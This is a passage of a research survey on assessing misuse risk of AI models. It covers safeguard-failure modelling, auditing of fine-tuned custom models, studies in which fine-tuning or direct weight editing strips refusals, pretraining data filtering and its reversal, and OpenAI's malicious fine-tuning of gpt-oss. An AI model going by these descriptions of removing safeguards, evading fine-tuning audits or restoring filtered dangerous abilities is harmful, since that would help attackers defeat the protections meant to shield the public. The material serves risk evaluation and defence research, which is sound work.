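Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they think developers can choose cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but a capable assistant might tempt more people to try. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes a later set of cyber risk models, accounts for this by separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Better data may be slow to arrive because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rapid development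 and deployment make it difficult to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

### What happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working

A good result before release may not last, because many more people will look for weaknesses after release and share what they find. The developer in the example therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with months to search and money to buy methods of bypassing the safeguards on black markets, as a novice might. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

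Anthropic runs a standing programme that could supply part of this evidence. Outside researchers can report suspected ways around Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the company reviews their reports. But Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe such a failure is, so how far a report should raise the risk estimate remains a matter of judgement.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary; it stands for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which novices start attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a method that defeats all the safeguards becomes available, and the assistant starts to behave like the unprotected model. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and advance faster from then on.

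The risk rises gradually because an attempt takes weeks or months, even with full access. In the example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards fail, so a developer that needs a month to respond has about two months to discover the failure. The three-month figure depends on the example's settings and is not based on observations of real attackers.

The most important claim in the case is that the uplift model gives an upper bound on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If this bound is below the threshold, the developer has time to act. The developer does not have to show that the safeguards will keep working, or that the model would be harmless if it stayed online without them.

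The argument works only for harms that take time to carry out. If someone could cause a disaster within a few days of defeating the safeguards, a response that takes a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

### How the length of exposure changes the risk

A simpler calculation shows why withdrawal matters so much. Once safeguards have failed,

expected incidents = attempts per month × added chance of success per attempt × months of exposure.

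Suppose there are 2 attempts per month, and access to the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.001. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Months of exposure | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A host cuts off access after half a month | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| A host has six such failures over three years | 3 | 0.006 |
| A developer publishes the weights, counting only the first three years | 36 | 0.072 |

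The model is equally dangerous in every row. Publishing it leads to 72 times as many expected incidents as a single half-month failure, and 12 times as many as six such failures.

The host's advantage depends on noticing nearly every failure. If it stops nine failures out of ten after half a month but overlooks the tenth for a year, the average exposure is 1.65 months, and expected incidents per failure rise to 0.0033. Most of that comes from the tenth failure.

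The last row stops at 36 months, but people can keep copies of published weights indefinitely, so the exposure has no natural end. Total expected incidents can still level off if the added chance of success shrinks, perhaps because defences improve or because attackers can get equally good help elsewhere. If that added chance halved every year, expected incidents would be 0.024 in the first year and 0.012 in the second, and would never exceed 0.048 in total. If it doubled every year as people found better ways to train and use the model, expected incidents would total 0.168 over the first three years.

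A developer that publishes weights has little control over which of these happens. It could help to strengthen society's defences, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped write the Clymer case, and its summary of the case, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, lists such work as an alternative route to safety. In the uplift model, stronger defences would lower the damage from an attack or the chance that one succeeds. This requires a separate argument, because the developer can no longer shorten the exposure by withdrawing access.

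### Whether the argument works for hosted fine-tuning

Clymer and colleagues wrote their case for an assistant that customers can question but not retrain, and fine-tuning weakens several of its arguments. They argue that the safeguards will stay in place partly because no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them, but a fine-tuning customer can weaken refusals directly. They also dismiss tampering with the training data, arguing that nobody able to do it would plausibly want to help novices, but with hosted fine-tuning the novice may supply the data.

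The simulation also assumes that an assistant with failed safeguards behaves like the unprotected version, but a customer might make it more capable by adding knowledge. The host would therefore have to base *u*(*t*) on the strongest version that customers could train, which again requires the extra claim about fine-tuning that an inability case needs. Daily retraining would also help less, because improvements to the standard assistant would not automatically reach copies that customers had already trained. Updated classifiers could still check those copies' answers.

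**Detecting a harmful custom model.** A host can inspect a custom model before anyone uses it, so catching a harmful one then prevents any exposure. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company screens the training data, then holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks it if too many answers are harmful. Both checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so a model that had learned to give dangerous help with biology or hacking might pass them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test, with a pass mark for each category of harm.

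*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a more thorough inspection by an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent had the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. It could look for suspicious patterns, question both versions and run tests suited to what it found. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. The test set contained five harmless custom models and eight harmful ones, all eight of which had passed the existing checks. The agent carried out more than 1,400 audits using different sets of tools.

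With every tool available, a single audit detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Allowing 5% false alarms raised detection only to 60.1%, and allowing none cut it to 6.2%. Combining ten audits worked better when no false alarms were allowed. With only the training data and the two models to examine, the combined audit caught 49.4% of harmful jobs, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

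The false-alarm rate is uncertain because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, all involving the same five models. A rate of 1% therefore means one false alarm. Even a true rate of 1% could be a burden, because a person would have to sort through the flagged jobs. If 10 jobs in 10,000 were harmful, the agent would flag about 6 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Some alarms were partly justified, because harmless training had accidentally weakened a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still frequently evade the agent.

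Newer methods look for other signs. *CANARY* (2026) searches a model's internal activity, which a host can inspect, for traces of harmful training, because a small amount of harmful data may leave the model's ordinary answers looking safe. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a custom model with its original version to find tasks on which someone has planted biased content. In a study of more than 200 models, it raised few false alarms but missed most of the tampered models when the affected task was not on its list of candidates. Its results also show that changes from harmless fine-tuning are hard to tell apart from tampering. These detection rates are too low for a host to assume it will catch a harmful custom model before release, so the case still depends on monitoring the model in use.

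Microsoft does not let customers download models that they fine-tune for its serverless service. A host that keeps the weights can stop serving a custom model as soon as it decides to, so most of the delay is likely to come from noticing the problem and making the decision. For GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, OpenAI warns a customer organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests and cuts off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. It can block an individual user sooner when it is highly confident of a violation. The guide sets no equivalent period for disabling a custom model.

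Seven days would fit within the half-month in the worked example if monitoring detected the requests almost immediately. Otherwise, the model could stay online much longer. The exposure would eventually end when OpenAI retired the model, which is scheduled for January 2027 for custom versions of GPT-4.1.

A banned customer could also try to return under another name. Fine-tuning takes OpenAI's customers only minutes or hours, so they could quickly rebuild a lost model, and identity checks would have to provide most of the delay. OpenAI bans jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning, which makes a new account much less useful.

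Withdrawing access stops further help, but the user keeps what they have learned, along with any saved answers, working software and the original training data. In the uplift model, a novice who loses access would continue from the point they had reached, at the slower pace of someone without the assistant. An attack could therefore succeed months after the host disabled the model, and a fair count of incidents resulting from the period of access has to include it.

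Someone could also use saved answers to train another model. OpenAI's guide recommends this for ordinary work, because a smaller model trained on a large model's answers can perform similarly on a specific task. If the new model were open-weight, the host could not withdraw access to it. The new model would probably be worse than the original outside that task, but it might be good enough for a narrow harmful task. The host would then need to show that nobody could collect enough useful answers before it cut off access, which is stricter than showing that nobody could complete an attack in that time.

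## Experiments on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Tests on many models mostly support the assumption of total safeguard failure for refusals. The assumption would be too pessimistic if fine-tuning removed refusals only occasionally, or only by ruining the model, and a developer could then fairly count refusals as evidence that the model is safe. The evidence is more mixed for pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns it.

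### Whether refusals survive

Murphy and colleagues say that earlier attacks on models' refusals removed only some of them, made the answers worse, or no longer get past the moderation systems of hosted services. In 2025, the FAR.AI group reported that fine-tuned versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied with most harmful requests, including ones about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and mostly kept their general ability. *FAR.AI 2025 Q1*, the institute's summary of its work early that year, names GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and the open-weight DeepSeek R1. None of the companies seems to have publicly disputed the results.

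Those models are now old, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the newest closed models because the companies do not let customers fine-tune them. The largest follow-up, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), therefore used open-weight models. It tested attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights each, including five with extra defences against tampering. Some of the researchers work at FAR.AI, so this was not a fully independent check.

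The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 models and ran an automated search for the most effective settings of each kind. An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. A tampered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge exam. The most harmful qualifying version of each model scored above 0.74. Smaller experiments on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, produced scores of 0.86 or more.

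When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule about general knowledge and looked only for the most harmful-sounding answers, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with any request but might be of little use to an attacker. A red team that makes the same mistake could underestimate the danger, because it would be measuring the ability of a model it had damaged.

The accidental weakening of refusals that Stanford HAI described can also be large. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%.

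Planning for refusals to fail completely is therefore reasonable whenever outsiders can fine-tune the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, concludes from similar evidence that restricting the release of weights does not address the more fundamental vulnerability, because hosted models have it too. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments give little reason to think that a host's monitoring and its ability to withdraw a model would also fail.

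### The safety gap

If a model can lose its refusals, its developer needs to know how much more harm it could help with once they are gone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), also from FAR.AI, proposes a way to measure this. It defines effective dangerous capability as a model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this ability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

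Measuring it directly would require a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate it from two separate tests. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, but people with dangerous knowledge tend to do well on them. The other test is a set of openly harmful requests, which measures how often the model complies. The estimate is

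effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

This has the same form as *h* = *c* × *q* in the baking example. To stop refusals from lowering the accuracy score, the researchers take whichever of the four answer letters the model rates most probable as its answer, even if it would have refused.

The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has 405 billion weights, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the harmful biology requests. Its effective dangerous capability was therefore 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, its accuracy was still 85%, but it complied with 80% of the harmful requests, which raised its effective dangerous capability to 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between the two values, about 0.65.

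The table gives the biology results for five Llama models. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates.

| Weights | Accuracy after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
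| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards left accuracy almost unchanged at every model size. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow, and the largest model's gap is about twice the smallest's. But the gap narrows at 70 billion weights because that model already complied with 18% of harmful requests before anyone attacked it, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the model is safer.

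Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models show the same problem more clearly. As released, the smallest model complied with 74% of harmful biology requests, and fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its accuracy. Its safety gap was about −0.15, compared with 0.60 for the largest model. Much of this difference comes from the large model's better refusals. An assurance case that assumes total safeguard failure should therefore use the model's capability after safeguards are removed, rather than the gap. In the Llama table, that capability rises at every step.

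Even that figure depends on how well the testers removed the safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried editing the weights directly, without training. This raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's compliance to 98%. Its effective dangerous capability was then about 0.73, higher than the fine-tuned 405-billion-weight model's 0.68, although the smaller model knows less. Direct editing also left the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions almost unchanged, while fine-tuning usually lowered it by 10 to 30 percentage points. A developer that tried only one method could underestimate its model's effective dangerous capability.

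The measure also doesn't correct for guessing. With four options per question, a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would score 0.25, so the scores are not the probability that a model helps successfully. A correction would lower the smallest Llama's result after removal from 0.33 to about 0.25, and the largest's from 0.68 to 0.64. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at dangerous tasks than at harmless questions about the same subject, in which case the product overestimates the danger.

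### Filtering the pretraining data

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities without fundamentally removing them. The unchanged accuracy scores in the Llama experiment fit this description. Filtering the pretraining data could work differently, because a model that has never seen the filtered material may not develop the capability at all.

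*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for filtering training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute led the study. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon.

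Their filter began with a list of key terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents on such topics. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small language model to check the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, so it removed only about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers trained the filtered models on as much text as the unfiltered one, so a smaller amount of training could not explain their lack of knowledge about these topics.

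The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank version of the WMDP biology questions, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, language and common sense that excluded biology. Filtering may still have made the models less useful to biologists, since the filter erred on the side of removing too much, including some harmless material.

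O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, each of which is one adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much training as the comparison defences, which the researchers had added to finished models, could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly disabled those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

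How much protection this gives depends on how hard the fine-tuning would be for an attacker. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the tokens used to pretrain the models, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand for little extra money. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

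Good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That could use up the budget of the novice in the Clymer case, who has less than $30,000. Cost would be less of an obstacle if the weights were published, because a well-funded group could retrain the model and share it. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

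### Supplying the missing information at run time

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. In the baking example, Model B's training data contained no cookbooks, but a customer could paste a recipe into the prompt and ask for help following it. Many AI systems can also search the web, so the model might find the recipe itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats. A closed-book version gave the models only the questions, while an open-book version also gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so filtering had removed knowledge without removing the ability to use it when it was provided.

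Another defence, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it deals with a forbidden topic. This defence did better on the open-book test. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when they were given the answer. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

The open-book test was easy for the models because each abstract had been chosen to make its question trivial. A real project would require finding the right documents, judging which to trust and connecting many steps. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, a developer can't assume that ignorance of a subject will stop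 a model from working with good reference material.

### Genome models that recovered filtered abilities

Filtering has done worse in Evo 2, an open-weight genome model that is trained on DNA sequences instead of text and can predict the effects of genetic changes. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and similar organisms out of the training data. Two studies then tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing abilities.

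*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes fine-tuning Evo 2 on the kind of viral data its developers had left out. The resulting model predicted unfamiliar viral sequences better than both the original model and a control fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement did not come merely from practice with viruses of any kind. The fine-tuned model also recovered a weak ability to identify significant variants of a virus absent from its fine-tuning data, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

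The other study introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for models trained on biological data. Scale, an AI data and evaluation company that worked on the study with several universities and safety organisations, reports that less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single processor restored an ability that filtering was meant to remove. Some of the ability had apparently survived the filtering. Without fine-tuning the model, the researchers found information in its internal activity that predicted dangerous properties about as well as information from unfiltered models.

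Here too, the model was not very good at the tasks. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true effects, which Scale considers far too low for reliable misuse. A developer might therefore still be able to argue that Evo 2 cannot cause severe harm. But because the filter contributed little, the argument would have to rest on the general weakness of such models, and it would no longer hold once someone built a better model.

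These results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since the models and tests are so different. The results may differ because the abilities depend on different kinds of information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data. A fact about a laboratory method may appear in a few thousand papers. But patterns in viral genes may partly resemble those in the many other genomes Evo 2 was trained on, so the model could infer some of what was missing.

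Filtering also seems to do little about a model's general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing any rare facts. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider research that removing material on an entire scientific field can give lasting protection, but removing a narrow topic or discouraging a type of behaviour does not. They add that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, so success may also depend on details that developers rarely publish. In hacking, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, and it is not clear that a filter could remove only what helps attackers.

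### How filtering can support an inability argument

If filtering the training data has really removed an ability, the developer can use its absence as evidence that the model is safe, even when assuming that every safeguard fails. The developer cannot use refusals this way, because they are among the safeguards assumed to fail. The developer still has to show that the ability is missing and that an attacker could not restore it cheaply, and a low score on the released model is not enough to show either.

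Quick recovery during fine-tuning is one sign that an ability was hidden rather than removed. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge of a topic, can produce test scores as low as filtering does. In *Deep Ignorance*, the circuit-breaking models did slightly worse than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice biology questions. But fine-tuning soon restores what unlearning appears to have deleted, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. A filtered model usually improves more gradually, as expected if it were learning the subject for the first time.

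*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) directly compares data filtering with unlearning, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a common unlearning method. Undoing a filter that removed individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as much. Filtering words and phrases instead of whole documents therefore made a much bigger difference than filtering documents instead of unlearning.

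For an inability case, these experiments mean that the red team must attempt relearning when it builds its version of the model. Suppose a model trained on filtered data scores 5% on the proxy tasks, against a danger threshold of 30%. After the red team trains it on the missing material, it scores 16%, and when it is also given reference documents, it scores 33%. The original 5% would be accurate but irrelevant, because the claim is about what an attacker could make of the model. If the last score were 18% instead, and the red team had used data at least as good as an attacker could get, the filtering would support the case.

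The developer must also repeat the test on each new model, because resistance may change with size. The token-level study found that larger models needed less fine-tuning data, relative to the computing power used in pretraining, to recover the missing knowledge. A result from a model with 7 billion weights is therefore weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

### Tamper resistance in 2026

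Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard, or the absence of an ability, survives changes to a model's weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to increase it, and their own papers often report that a defence withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues say that when outside teams attack these defences, even the best withstand only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

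Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. In a separate test of a ready-made model with a defence called TAR, the defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended original.

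Some defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack. With careful adjustment, one called Booster cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. No adjusted defence brought the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version of the same kind of attack. Booster might reduce the accidental loss of refusals, or slow an attacker if a host restricts their training options. It would not help much once the weights were public.

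For hosts of fine-tuned models, *HyperSafe* proposes attaching a separate safety network that scores each prompt for danger without changing the model's weights. Someone running a downloaded model could leave the network out.

The most promising recent results for open weights come from changing pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then used some of them in brief, regular steps that trained the model to predict medical text less well. They trained models of four sizes, the largest with about 1 billion weights, and measured how much fine-tuning each needed to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

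At the largest size, a model with both filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the roughly 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining gave only about 1.5 times the resistance of filtering. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model, though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest. The models lost little general ability but got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

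The 0.10 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 300 million that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, because the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which may improve as the model picks up the style of such papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions about specific hazards. The choice of test also affects how effective suppression appears. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones at the end of the longest attack, but by then they scored no lower than models with word-level filtering. Nobody has yet shown that suppression works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

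Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make this take a lot of both. They also point out that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning, and less often against other changes, such as merging two models or deleting some of the weights. A defence that survives every published fine-tuning attack could still fail against one of these.

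Developers' practice lags behind the research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports filtering personal data and sexual content out of the pretraining text, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

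## Experiments that train a model to be as dangerous as possible

Most of the attacks in the previous section were meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss language models on 5 August 2025, its researchers removed the larger model's refusals and also trained it to be better at biology and hacking. In terms of the baking example, they tried to raise *q* as well as *c*.

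Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, and whether releasing it would give attackers abilities they could not already get from existing models.

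### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the experiment understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can give a finished model a lot of extra training, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The budget alone may not stop this attacker from training a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The main obstacles are therefore a lack of expertise and data, along with the cost of failed attempts.

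OpenAI's researchers played the attacker using the company's best reinforcement learning methods, so their training was probably better than most real attackers could manage. It is less clear how much computing power they used. OpenAI put off estimating the costs of adversarial fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test came close to spending as much as an attacker could.

### Removing refusals and raising ability

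OpenAI first gave gpt-oss-120b further reinforcement learning to remove its refusals. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These results agree with the outside experiments on other models. OpenAI then had the helpful-only version it needed to measure the model's abilities.

The researchers then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialised problems with web search, because OpenAI had found earlier that web access substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. In early results, the model was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added training data aimed at that weakness. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises,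 giving it a web browser and a computer terminal with security tools.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers did not try to raise gpt-oss's ability in this area. They argued that the model was far from the "High" threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to make much difference, since it had already been trained on many software and research tasks. OpenAI still ran its self-improvement tests on the released model and the helpful-only version.

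A model with web access can find the answers to a public test instead of working them out. For the hacking exercises, the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions, as well as any page that gave an exercise's name or hidden text. They saw no cheating. They kept the hardest, professional-level exercises out of the training data and used them for the final test. They used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

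### Results in biology

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High". For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse and could search the web. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They tested these without web access or extra training, and used special prompts and repeated attempts to get past refusals.

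The table lists the four main biology tests. The human scores come from PhD biologists, and an "80th-percentile expert" is one who scored higher than about 80% of the others.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that normally require laboratory experience or contacts in the field | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
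| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about how people create biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | 42% for the median expert, 54% on the higher baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in a protocol that is not available online | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below the experts |

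The released model scored 0% on the questions that required long written answers because it refused to answer them, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts.

On the two tests of debugging protocols, by contrast, fine-tuned gpt-oss remained below expert level even after training aimed at this skill. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored lower than o3 on three of the four tests and one point higher on the fourth, Tacit Knowledge. That lead may be noise, because o3 came first on the same test in OpenAI's model card, which covers the released version of gpt-oss rather than the near-final version used in the paper.

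The comparison with other open-weight models is less clear. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three other models on the written answers. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three, both before and after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. That seems fair, but gpt-oss had its clearest lead in hands-on troubleshooting, where written knowledge is least likely to be enough.

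Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the web browser, and less came from the specialised training. An attacker could therefore have got much of the improvement without spending millions of dollars, because removing refusals is cheap and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse the web.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more sets of questions, which covered human pathogens, basic molecular biology, problems in virology experiments, and rare expert knowledge. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. To test R1 with web access, the researchers used Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

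SecureBio also questioned the models by hand and gave them longer tasks. In these tests, it found fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1, but less reliable and less thorough than o3. The question sets had not shown this gap with o3, which suggests that short questions can miss differences that would matter to someone relying on the model for a whole project. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, the virology test used only the 101 questions that did not need them. OpenAI counts the inability to process images as a further limit on the model's usefulness in a laboratory.

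### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking ability. Its score on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error and was still 3 percentage points below the score OpenAI's model card gives for o3. A model passed an exercise if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but its researchers expected a security professional to solve most of the exercises.

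The models also tried five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker must link several steps into a complete operation. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% without help. In the paper, some models succeeded with hints, but in the model card none did.

Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests. Web access also made little difference. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising ideas too early, faults that had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues think more training on hacking did not fix these faults because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in carrying out long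 tasks.

The researchers then tried methods other than reinforcement learning. They trained the model on successful solutions written by a stronger internal model, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. Clymer and colleagues had favoured supervised fine-tuning for showing that a model lacks an ability, but here it worked no better than reinforcement learning. However, the demonstrations came from another model and covered only exercises which that model could already solve.

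### More attempts and more computing power

A real attacker can keep trying until something works. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results. If *p* is the chance of solving an exercise in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

The exponent α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. If *p* is 10%, reaching a 75% chance of success would take about 13 attempts when α is 1, but about 173 when α is 0.5.

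OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set, though it described the estimate as naive. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for weaknesses might well make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system probably could not do so without being noticed. The result may therefore support an inability argument for attacks on live systems but not for searches of private copies.

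In biology, the researchers had many copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question in the Tacit Knowledge test and took the most common answer. This did not improve the score. Voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

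### The effect of removing biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had weakened the model, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After they removed both models' refusals, the models did about equally well on biology.

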